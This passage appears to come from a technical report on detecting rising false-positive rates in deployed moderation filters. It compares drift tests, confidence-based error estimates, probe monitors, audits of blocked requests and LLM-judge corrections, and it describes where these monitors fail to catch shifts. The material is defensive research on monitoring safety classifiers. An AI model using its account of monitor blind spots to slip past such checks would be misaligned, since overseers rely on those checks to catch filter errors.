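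The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to the extremes. DataEval's *Anderson-Darling (AD)*, a page of software documentation, gives the weight as 1 / (F(1 − F)), where F is the cumulative distribution function, and recommends the test for rare events. The weight is 4 at the median and 101 where F is 0.99. This helps operators who don't know where in the distribution to look, but operators usually know the filter's threshold.

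The main problem with PSI is its conventional cutoffs. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 example by Lewis, who named the index. In that example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. By these cutoffs, the stricter filter's 0.0018 is far too low to prompt action, while the value for the medical questions is high enough for the operator to consider rebuilding the model.

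These cutoffs are also the same for every sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 items in ten bins, PSI reached 0.25 in about 24% of them even though the distribution had not changed. With 500 items and a moderate real shift, PSI reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples.

When nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a better cutoff. If the operator treats January's shares as exact, about 6,000 requests from June give an 80% chance of detecting the stricter filter. This test is as good as testing the block rate, but only because one of the bins begins exactly at the threshold.

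In very large samples, a test like this flags trivial changes. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerance set in advance. An operator could similarly test whether the blocked share has risen by more than, say, 0.1 percentage points.

MMD is particularly poor at detecting drift in small groups. If one topic's share of traffic grows by a fraction ε at the expense of everything else, MMD² is ε² times its value for a complete switch to that topic, so growth of one percentage point produces a ten-thousandth of that value.

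Experiments on images show the same weakness. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two standard image collections in various ways and compared methods of detecting the change. The best method overall ran KS tests on the output scores of an ordinary image classifier. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of the shifts that affected every image but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten. The extra wrong blocks in the example affect a much smaller share, one request in 280.

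### A trial on four safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested KS monitoring on four moderation filters, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. After each new prompt, the monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams in which nothing changed.

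In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. It eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the remaining 13.2% failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The delay varied by classifier, and paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to detect with one classifier and 86 with another.

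Leong warns that these results measure how well the monitor detects changes in scores, not losses in accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so even a classifier that judged all of them correctly would have set off the alarm. The study did not test whether the monitor could detect a rise in false positives.

The changes were also much larger than creep, since the new prompts completely replaced the old ones. When Leong simulated streams that mixed old and new kinds of prompts, the KS monitor detected the change 80% of the time only once the new kind made up 20% of traffic. Cumulative-sum alarms, which add up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, the smallest share in the simulation. The extra wrong blocks in the example make up only 0.36% of traffic.

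False alarms would also be a practical problem. Depending on the classifier, 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without a change set off the alarm. At those rates, a service with a million requests a day, or 2,000 stretches of that length, would have 40 to 190 false alarms daily.

For one classifier, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong added ordinary conversations, code and creative writing to the harmless prompts. Recalibrating the alarm on this mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

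Before this test, Leong removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, on the grounds that such prompts were not benign. This removed 62% of the creative-writing prompts. Some of them may well have been harmful, but any harmless ones were the false positives an operator wants to find.

### Harmless and harmful shift

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* calls a shift harmful if it makes a model's performance excessively worse.

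*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift by the model's accuracy, not by what users send. A wave of attacks is a harmless shift if the filter handles it well, whereas a wave of homework questions that the filter blocks is a harmful one.

The size of a shift is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran a tumour-detection model on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the reference hospitals. Measured by MMD, both sets of images had shifted about 25 times as much as ordinary variation would explain. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, the shift at the second hospital was about twice as large as at the first. Yet the model's ability to tell tumours from normal tissue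 fell by about 0.25 at the first hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and improved slightly at the second.

A shift can even make a model's task easier. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model that predicted incomes from 1994 US census data was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on women than on men, the reference group.

Some shifts reflect a change in measurement. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit for marketing, all customers gain an enquiry and look riskier, though their risk hasn't changed. A filter could have a similar problem if a software update added a standard malware warning to every document the filter reads.

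Seasonal traffic causes shifts that return every year. Biology questions may increase before school exams and fall again in the summer, so comparing June with the previous June is often better than comparing it with January. Predictable shifts can still be harmful, because if the filter wrongly blocks many biology questions, its false-positive rate rises each exam season.

For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference window, which moves forward so that gradual changes in harmless traffic don't keep setting off the alarm. But a rolling reference also hides creep, for the same reason that comparing each version of a filter only with the previous one does. An operator can use a rolling reference to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect creep.

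### When confidence stays high

Average confidence is another popular statistic to monitor, on the theory that a failing classifier becomes less sure. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, using classifiers that judge whether a comment is toxic from its embedding. They distorted the embeddings without changing the classifiers, to imitate an update to the embedding model.

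The classifier's ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Yet its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8.

A fall from 0.85 to 0.73 would be easy to detect in any large sample, but the operator could not have known how serious it was, or whether the errors were wrong blocks or missed violations.

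Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may not resemble their artificial distortion. The distortion may also have been much larger than they suggest. They describe a shift of about one degree in the direction of each embedding, but their formula for one version adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's roughly 900 or 1,000 numbers, which would turn an embedding of length 1 by about 30 degrees. The experiment is good evidence that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but it gives little reason to expect such a collapse from a routine update.

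### Slices, and a monitor for the opposite error

Slicing, which means testing each language or topic separately, makes a change in a small group easier to detect. Suppose Greek speakers send 1% of requests and the filter's block rate in Greek rises from 1% to 3%. The overall block rate rises from 1.00% to 1.02%, and the operator would need about 3.9 million requests per period for an 80% chance of detecting that. Testing Greek separately would require only about 760 Greek requests per period, or about 76,000 requests in total, for the same chance.

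With 20 languages and ten topics, though, there are 200 slices to test, and about ten would raise a false alarm each time at the 5% level. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The operator would then need about 2,000 Greek requests instead of 760, still far fewer than the overall test requires.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments on news sites, and ran five kinds of monitor on newer ones. The monitor for overall changes in wording raised no alarm, reaching 0.08 against a threshold of 0.30, even though the share of comments attacking people for their identity had risen by 3.25 percentage points. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier had also risen, by 1.23 points. The share that the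 classifier flagged as toxic, which corresponds to a block rate, had barely changed.

DriftGuard has an error monitor that counts missed violations, but none of its monitors counts wrongly blocked content. The error monitor also used true labels, which the researchers had because they used stored data. For live use, they suggest substitutes for these labels, such as delayed reviews or disagreement between models.

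When a DriftGuard monitor raises an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples, a quarter of them harmless comments that the classifier is likely to flag. In a second experiment, Xin and colleagues tested a classifier on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech and harmless text that people wrote to fool such classifiers. Retraining and resetting the threshold raised the detection rate from 71% to 85%. They don't report the false-positive rate, but their other figures imply that it rose from about 63% to about 71%. A system that responds only to missed violations can therefore cause the over-refusal that an operator is trying to detect.

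### Following up an alarm

A shift alarm gives the operator a reason to look at the requests, but it doesn't measure the filter's errors. Even the direct test on the block rate, the most sensitive in the example, can't distinguish 3,600 extra wrong blocks from 3,600 extra attacks. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same shift can also come from a change in the population or a fault in the data pipeline, which need different repairs.

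Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to find the requests most worth reading. The operator trains a new classifier to tell January's requests from June's, then has people label the ones it most confidently assigns to June. If the filter makes many mistakes on these, the shift is probably harmful. In their own tests, this method correctly identified a harmless shift in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The official training and test sets differed because the sixes in one leaned slightly to the right.

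The operator chose these requests for being unusual, so their error rate is not a reliable estimate of the filter's overall error rate. If reviewers found that the filter had wrongly blocked 20 of the 100 most June-like requests, the false-positive rate across all traffic could still be well under 1%.

An operator looking for over-refusal could do better by comparing only the blocked requests from each month. In a million requests, the example's 3,600 extra wrong blocks are 0.36% of June's traffic but 26% of June's blocks. If they concern a topic that the filter seldom blocked in January, a classifier trained on the two sets of blocks is much more likely to pick them out. This works even if only the filter changed, provided the operator has kept the text of January's blocks.

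## Can the error rate be estimated from the filter's own outputs?

If the filter's scores are calibrated, an operator can estimate the number of mistakes from the scores alone. A blocked request that scores 0.95 has a 5% chance of being harmless, and one that scores 0.60 has a 40% chance. Adding up these chances over all blocked requests gives the expected number of wrong blocks. A shift in the filter's scores or verdicts doesn't by itself show whether the filter is making more mistakes.

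### Adding up the chances

Suppose a filter blocks every request that scores 0.5 or more, and it has blocked five.

| Score | Chance that the block is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Total | 1.20 |

The operator should expect 1.2 wrong blocks, a wrong-block share of 24%. In general,

expected wrong blocks = Σ (1 − score), over the blocked requests

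*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives this formula and a matching one for missed violations, the sum of the scores of the allowed requests. The operator can estimate the false-positive rate by dividing the expected number of wrong blocks by the expected number of harmless requests, which is the sum of (1 − score) over all requests, blocked or not.

With only five blocks, the true number of mistakes could easily differ from 1.2. There is a 23% chance that none is wrong and a 7% chance that three or more are. With 10,000 blocks and 1,900 expected mistakes, as in January's example, the true number would be within about 77 of the estimate 95% of the time. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proved that the average of calibrated confidence scores is an unbiased estimate of a model's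 accuracy and converges on the true value as the sample grows. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to other measures calculated from counts of right and wrong verdicts.

The margin of 77 accounts for random variation but not for bad calibration. If the blocked requests score 0.05 too high on average, the estimate undercounts wrong blocks by 500.

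### Which changes move the estimate

The estimate responds correctly when an operator lowers the threshold. If the lower threshold blocks another 1,000 requests with an average score of 0.7, the expected number of wrong blocks rises by 300.

Retraining the filter can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a retrained classifier scores the five blocked requests 0.05 higher than before. All five are still blocked and the same ones are harmless, but the expected number of wrong blocks falls from 1.20 to 0.95. If the new classifier also raises a harmless request's score from 0.40 to 0.90, the filter wrongly blocks one more request, but the estimate rises by only 0.10. When a filter becomes stricter by scoring everything higher, a smaller share of its blocks therefore appears to be wrong. The operator has to recalibrate the scores on labelled requests after each retraining.

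Concept shift doesn't change the estimate. Suppose the requests that scored 0.95 and 0.90 asked for chapters of a novel that has since entered the public domain. Both blocks are now certainly wrong, so the expected number of wrong blocks is 1 + 1 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.45 = 3.05. The scores haven't changed, so the estimate is still 1.20.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers automated risk decisions, lists concept shift as the main blind spot of confidence monitoring. It notes that some methods can follow a gradual, smooth shift, but a copyright expiring overnight is an abrupt one. Kivimäki and colleagues write that concept shift can't be reliably detected without labels, so they recommend these estimators only where it isn't expected.

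A traffic shift is the easier case, but it can also spoil the calibration. Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on artificial data, then tested them on batches of 500 cases with a growing share of hard ones. For two of the classifiers, XGBoost and LightGBM, the estimated accuracy was off by about 1 percentage point at every level of shift, roughly what chance alone would produce in batches that small.

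Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, did much worse when the true boundary between the classes was curved. As the hard cases increased, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, close to chance, and the estimates were off by an average of 26.8 points. A calibration check at launch would not have detected this problem, because after calibration the classifier's scores were almost perfect on the original data.

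Across all the classifiers, the error in the estimate correlated with the calibration error at 0.98 or higher, so estimating accuracy without labels depends largely on keeping the scores calibrated. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for keeping them calibrated as traffic shifts, though it was designed for tabular data, not text.

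### Why every method needs an assumption

Even a better estimator would need assumptions, because different error rates can produce the same logs. Suppose a filter blocks every request that mentions a pathogen. In January, 10,000 of a million requests mention one, of which 8,000 are violations and 2,000 are harmless. Another 2,000 violations mention no pathogen and get through. In June, 20,000 of a million requests mention a pathogen, and the filter blocks them all.

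| Explanation for June | Wrong blocks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Users ask about pathogens more often, with the same mix of harmless and harmful questions | 4,000 | 0.41% |
| Violations are more common, but violations and harmless requests are each worded as before | About 1,975 | 0.20% |

January's false-positive rate was also 0.20%. So the rate has doubled if the first explanation (a traffic shift) is right, and hasn't changed if the second is. Statisticians call the second case label shift. The operator's log is identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the log must give the same answer in both, which is wrong in at least one of them. If the policy may have changed too, the number of wrong blocks could be anything from zero to 20,000.

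*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data only if their assumptions about the shift determine how likely each label is for each new item. This is true even if they know everything about the old data, including its labels, and everything about the new data except its labels. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as solving the original classification problem. No single method therefore works for every kind of shift.

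An operator often has outside information that supports one assumption over another. It knows when it last changed the policy, and it may know that a university signed up in May.

### Other estimators and what they assume

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which doesn't require the filter's confidence scores to match how often it is correct. The operator starts with labelled requests on which the filter makes, say, 2% errors, and finds the confidence level that 2% of those requests fall below. If 3% of June's requests fall below the same level, the estimated error rate for June is 3%. The method assumes that the share of requests below this level still equals the error rate after the distribution of requests shifts.

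In tests mostly on images, the method by Garg and colleagues gave estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In simulations by Kivimäki and colleagues, however, it increasingly overstated the errors as the shift grew, while the plain average of calibrated scores stayed accurate. The impossibility result makes this disagreement less surprising, since each method did well where its assumption held. Garg and colleagues used deep neural networks, which are seldom calibrated on unfamiliar data. Most moderation filters are also neural networks, so averaging may not work as well for them as it did for simpler models.

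The 3% would also combine wrong blocks with missed violations. To look for over-refusal, the operator would have to set a separate confidence level for blocked requests.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) combines several signals, such as the classifier's top score and how evenly it spreads its scores across the possible answers. A small model trained on labelled data turns these signals into a probability that each verdict is correct. The method then compares the average probability on new data with the average on a labelled test set. It returns "suitable" only if there is strong evidence that accuracy has not dropped by more than a chosen margin, and otherwise "inconclusive". This rule is sensible because a small or noisy sample can't pass as evidence that the filter is fine.

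On satellite images, the method detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points. Creep causes much smaller drops. When the false-positive rate rises from 0.19% to 0.55%, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.36 points, so the filter would still count as "suitable" with a margin of 3 points. A smaller margin would help only if the estimated probabilities were accurate to a fraction of a point on new traffic. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this without assumptions. They consider it reasonable, for example, to assume that the new data come from a subgroup of the old. That might hold when the number of biology students grows, but not when users raise an entirely new subject.

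In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, an error estimator, to predict the first model's mistakes. The estimator can be quite inaccurate as long as it usually ranks large errors above small ones. Using labelled data, they choose a cutoff for its predictions so that at least 80% of the cases above it are real large errors. In production, they track the share of cases above the cutoff, with a confidence interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. The alarm goes off when the lower end of that interval exceeds the level in the labelled data.

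The guarantee against false alarms holds only if correct decisions that look like errors do not become more common. A new kind of jailbreak written as fiction could break this condition, because the filter would correctly block it but the error estimator would mark the blocks as doubtful. In the team's own tests, the condition held about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often less than 0.01, or one percentage point. That may be negligible for large shifts, but one percentage point is almost three times the rise in wrong blocks in the example.

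The method detected 83% of harmful shifts that the team created artificially, and 11% of its alarms were false. In a test on US census data, where models trained in one state predicted incomes in others, it detected 48% of harmful shifts with 2% false alarms. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1% of them. None of these tests involved a moderation filter.

### Separate estimates for allowed and blocked requests

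*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) presents an error estimator for safety classifiers that treats allowed and blocked items separately. The only possible mistake in a "safe" verdict is a missed violation, and the only possible mistake in an "unsafe" verdict is a wrong block. Over-blocking therefore shows up first among the "unsafe" verdicts, and a rise in doubtful verdicts there suggests a different problem from a rise among the "safe" ones.

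The method uses two probes that read the filter's internal activations. A safety classifier built from a language model computes many features that it doesn't use in its verdict, and a probe can use these to predict whether the verdict fits the operator's policy. Sandoval and Topcu trained one probe on "safe" verdicts and the other on "unsafe" ones. They got the correct verdicts by having GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, apply a written policy, and its verdicts agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items. They then calibrated each probe so that its output is the probability that the filter's verdict is correct.

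A simple calculation shows why sharing one calibration between the two verdicts is risky. Suppose that, at some probe score, "safe" verdicts are correct 95% of the time and "unsafe" verdicts only 60%. If 99% of the items with that score are "safe" verdicts, a shared calibration reports

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 60% = 94.65%

for both. This is almost right for the allowed items but hides most of the doubt about the blocked ones. Since real filters usually block only a small share of requests, the error would fall mainly on the estimate that matters for over-refusal.

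Most of the benefit came from training separate probes, and separate calibration then added almost nothing. Across three classifiers and two datasets, separate probes agreed with the policy more often than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons.

The system can also reverse a verdict that it estimates is more likely wrong than right. Reversing these verdicts increased every classifier's agreement with the policy but didn't always reduce over-blocking. For Meta's Llama Guard 3, the share of harmless items blocked fell from 4.1% to 2.6% on one dataset and rose from 4.9% to 8.0% on the other. An operator who tracked only overall agreement could install the system and not notice that it had made over-refusal worse.

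### An alarm on doubtful verdicts

To detect drift, Sandoval and Topcu count doubtful verdicts separately for allowed and blocked items. They keep one count of verdicts whose estimated chance of being correct is below 0.5 and another of those below 0.95. The higher cutoff provides most of the sensitivity because it also picks up verdicts that are probably right but less certain than usual.

Each counter feeds a cumulative-sum test. Suppose 5% of blocks are normally doubtful and the operator wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each doubtful block adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 to a running total, and every other block subtracts 0.054. The total cannot fall below zero. At the normal rate, 100 blocks lower it by about 1.7 on average, so it stays near zero. At 10%, 100 blocks raise it by about 2.1 on average, so it eventually crosses the alarm level.

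The tests used Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and replies. After 2,000 ordinary items, the share of injected items rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. Every natural category of harmful content in the collection mostly caused missed violations, so Sandoval and Topcu had to construct two over-blocking campaigns. One consisted of items that Llama Guard 3 blocked but GPT-5-Nano classified as safe. The other consisted of items that Llama Guard 3 blocked but human labelers had marked safe.

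The monitor detected each campaign in all 10 runs, at a median injected share of 5.7%. The first alarm always came from the blocked items, as it should have. Given how the share increased, the monitor had received only about 100 injected items by then.

These results are encouraging, but the shift was much larger than creep. At an injected share of 5.7%, one item in 18 is an extra wrong block, compared with one request in 280 in the example. Small changes might be easier to spot in a real service, which blocks so little that a few thousand extra wrong blocks would stand out. But about a fifth of the items in one of the study's evaluation pools were violations, and the tests don't show how the monitor would perform at a prevalence near 1%.

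The monitor also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on clean traffic, or 16%. Sandoval and Topcu had set it to allow up to 30%. Each run covered 19,000 items, so at the same rate a service with a million requests a day would get about eight false alarms daily. The 90 runs reused a single stream in different arrangements, so they capture less of the variety in ordinary traffic than 90 separate samples would.

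Monitoring the classifier's scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is simpler and did about as well in the only direct comparison. That comparison used ten campaigns of harmful content that the classifier tended to miss, with ten runs each.

| | Probe monitor | Score monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign runs detected | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Median injected share at first alarm | 11.5% | 13.4% |
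| False alarms on clean traffic | 14 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The probe monitor was slightly faster, possibly because it was set to a more sensitive level. Sandoval and Topcu didn't run the score monitor on the over-blocking campaigns, so there is no evidence that the probes are better at detecting over-refusal. Their main advantage is that they indicate which kind of mistake has probably increased. A version of average thresholded confidence, adapted to the same task, raised an alarm in all 90 clean runs because the share of low-confidence items rose from 6.1% in the data used to set the alarm to 7.3% in the clean traffic that followed.

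### Repairs that could add to the creep

After an alarm, the operator labels a few hundred recent items and retrains the probes. A repair is acceptable if the detection rate drops by no more than 5 percentage points and the false-positive rate rises by no more than 5. The accepted system's results then become the baseline for the next repair, so the false-positive rate could rise from 2% to 7% and then to 12% without any repair failing the check.

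The actual increases were much smaller. Of 79 accepted repairs, 25 raised the false-positive rate, none by as much as one percentage point, and 12 lowered it. But the repairs were made in response to missed violations, and they raised the rate about twice as often as they lowered it, so small increases could accumulate. Keeping the launch-day rate as a permanent limit would prevent that.

The alarm doesn't measure the false-positive rate. The average of the probes' estimates equals the true error rate only while the probes are calibrated to current traffic, and Sandoval and Topcu note that drift weakens that calibration. If the operator loosens its policy, the probes will keep scoring the old blocks as correct until someone retrains them on new labels.

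Sandoval and Topcu also point out that they simulated all the drift, tested detection on only one classifier and used only short exchanges in English. Their probes need access to the classifier's internal activations, which an operator has if it runs the classifier itself but usually not if it uses one through an API. A version that used only the classifier's score agreed with the policy nearly as often but found far fewer missed violations, because the classifier had confidently scored many of them as "safe". They don't report whether wrong blocks are equally hard to find from the score alone.

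## How much does a small sample of human labels add?

All of a filter's false positives are among the requests it blocked, so reviewers counting them can ignore the requests it allowed, which are 99% of the traffic in the running example. Their verdicts also don't depend on the assumptions that the estimators in the previous section needed, because a person who knows the current policy can judge a blocked request even if the traffic or the filter has changed since January.

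### Auditing the blocked requests

The example's filter blocked 10,000 of a million requests in both January and June, but 1,900 of January's blocks were wrong and 5,500 of June's. Suppose reviewers read 400 randomly chosen blocks from each month. If a share w of n audited blocks is wrong, the 95% interval is roughly

w ± 1.96 × √(w(1 − w) / n)

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 1% | 1% |
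| Wrong blocks among 400 audited | 76 | 220 |
| Wrong-block share | 19% ± 3.8 points | 55% ± 4.9 points |

A sample of 800 human labels reveals a difference between these two months that the block rate does not show. Collecting the labels takes about 27 hours at two minutes per block.

Sampling from all traffic would be far less efficient than sampling only blocks. A random sample of 400 of January's requests would include only about four blocks, and probably at most one wrong block. Reviewers would have to read about 49,000 random requests to estimate the number of wrong blocks as precisely as they could by reading 400 blocks.

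An audit also needs fewer items than a fresh set of canary prompts. When ten patches together doubled a false-positive rate of 0.2%, the operator needed about 11,700 new canaries per measurement to detect the rise. If the filter correctly blocks 8,000 requests per million both before and after the patches, the same rise increases the share of blocks that are wrong from 20% to 33%, and auditing about 170 blocks per measurement is enough to detect it. The first patch alone raises the share only from 20% to 21.6%. Detecting that would take about 10,500 audited blocks, roughly every block in a million requests, so for single patches it takes less labeling to run the old filter in shadow mode and label only the requests on which the two filters disagree.

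The sample has to include fallbacks as well as refusals. A random sample can also contain too few blocks from a small group to estimate that group's error rate precisely. Suppose biology questions account for 10% of blocks and 60% of those blocks are wrong, against 14.4% of the rest. A random sample of 400 would include about 40 biology blocks, giving a margin of error of 15 points for biology. If reviewers instead read 200 biology blocks and 200 others, and weight the results by each group's share of all blocks, the margin for biology shrinks to 7 points and the overall margin grows only from 3.8 to 4.4. Singh and colleagues found a difference between groups when they audited Bluesky's moderation labels, agreeing with 90.3% of the automated labels but only 75.5% of those that involved human oversight.

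An audit of blocked posts can't find violations that the filter missed. To find those, Singh and colleagues read a separate random sample of 1,000 posts from all of Bluesky's traffic, and found that the service had labelled only 22.2% of the unsafe ones. An operator that loosens its filter because of a block audit also needs a sample like this to see what the change let through.

### From the wrong-block share to the false-positive rate

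The false-positive rate f follows from the wrong-block share w, the block rate b and the prevalence π:

f = w × b / (1 − π)

For January this is 0.19 × 1% / 0.991, or 0.19%, with a 95% interval of 0.15% to 0.23%. For June it is 0.55%, with an interval of 0.50% to 0.60%.

The operator needs only a rough idea of the prevalence. January's estimate would be 0.190% if there were no violations and 0.200% if 5% of requests were violations. In the first section, a drop in prevalence of 0.1 percentage points changed the number of wrong blocks by almost half, because the operator had to subtract an unknown number of correct blocks from the total. The audit avoids this by counting the wrong blocks directly.

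The conversion still matters, because the wrong-block share can rise even if the filter has not become stricter. If half of January's attackers left, correct blocks would fall from 8,100 to 4,050 and wrong blocks would stay at 1,900. The wrong-block share would rise from 19% to 32%, but the block rate would fall to 0.595% and the false-positive rate would stay at 0.19%.

### Letting a model read the blocks

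An operator that has a stronger model re-read all 10,000 blocks, as described earlier, gets proxy labels, cheap stand-ins for true ones. The model, often called a judge, makes mistakes that bias the result. If the judge recognises a share r of the wrong blocks, and mistakenly reports a share e of the correct blocks as wrong, then

measured share = r × true share + e × (1 − true share)

Suppose r is 90% and e is 5%.

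| What the judge reads | True share of wrong blocks | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| January's blocks | 19% | 21% |
| June's blocks | 55% | 52% |
| All of January's traffic | 0.19% | 5.2% |

The judge is accurate enough on blocked requests to reveal the change. On all traffic, the same error rates make its figure 27 times too high, because the 5% of other requests it wrongly flags far outnumber the few real wrong blocks. Nearly all of those false reports would be about requests the filter had allowed, so giving the judge only blocked requests removes them.

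Anyone who measures violations in all traffic faces this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates, every day, the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. The system picks items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model labels them. An item that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much, so oversampling risky items doesn't bias the estimate. For three policies, the oversampling multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.

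The risk score affects only which items get labelled, so if it deteriorates, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased. In a simulation with a badly outdated score, the interval widened by 63% while the estimate moved by 0.2% of its value. An operator auditing blocks could use this design to read more of the blocks that scored just above the threshold, where mistakes are probably most common.

The bias from the labels themselves remains, and Dobi and colleagues describe it with the same formula as above. If 0.1% of views go to violations, a model that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everything else will report 0.19%. Solving the formula for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, borrowed from medical screening:

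true share = (measured share − e) / (r − e)

The correction's accuracy depends on the estimate of e. If the operator estimates e at 4.9% or 5.1% when it is really 5%, the corrected share for January's blocks is 19.1% or 18.9%, which is a harmless error. For all traffic, the same error in e gives 0.31% or 0.07% instead of 0.19%.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and checks that the bias stays within a tolerance. Before it uses a measurement, the model's labels must be close enough to the majority verdict of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people relabel a random part of each day's sample. Pinterest applies the correction when e exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest trend the system is meant to detect. After an alert, the model relabels the same items, and experts read the ones that moved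 the estimate most before anyone accepts the change as real.

### When the judge's mistakes follow a pattern

The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every kind of request. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested this on 1.25 million comments from news sites that crowd workers had labelled as toxic or not. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain the word "you", but 51% of those that contained it, or a similar word, four or more times. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% of the first group and 10% of the second.

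This tendency produced a false trend. Replies deeper in a conversation address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while the human labels showed it falling by 0.12 points. The standard correction for error rates made the estimate worse, raising the slope to 2.02 points per level. The correction divides by r − e, which reverses the flattening caused by random mistakes but also magnifies the effect of any mistakes that follow a pattern.

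If a judge of blocked requests had the same habit, it would recognise 88% of the wrong blocks without "you" but only 49% of those that use the word several times. If a filter began to over-block chatty, personal requests, the judge could then miss much of the over-blocking. This could happen even if the judge agreed well with human labels overall. Yue proved that even a labeller with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9, a very high level of agreement, could report a slope anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points.

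### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label without assuming anything about the judge's errors. The judge reads all N blocks, and people read a random n of them. Write J for the judge's verdict and Y for the human one, each 1 for a wrong block and 0 for a correct one. The estimate is

w = (1/N) Σ J + (1/n) Σ (Y − J)

where the first sum runs over all blocks and the second over those that people also read. In words, it is the judge's average plus a correction for how far the judge is off.

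Suppose the judge labels 2,115 of January's 10,000 blocks as wrong, or 21.15%. People also read 400 of the 10,000. Among those 400, the judge labels 85 as wrong and people label 76 as wrong. The correction is (76 − 85)/400, or −2.25 percentage points, so the estimate is 18.9%.

With the error rates above, the margin shrinks from 3.8 points to about 2.4. Random variation now comes only from the blocks where the judge and the reviewers disagree, about 6% of the total. The 400 human labels are as informative as about 1,040 would be without the judge.

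*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample size.

The variance formula in the same 2026 paper has one term that shrinks as the judge labels more items and another that shrinks only as people label more, so having the judge read more blocks eventually stops helping. A poor judge makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate. PPI++, a refinement, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that falls towards zero if the judge is uninformative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.78, and the 400 human labels combined with the judge's give an estimate about as precise as 1,200 human labels would alone.

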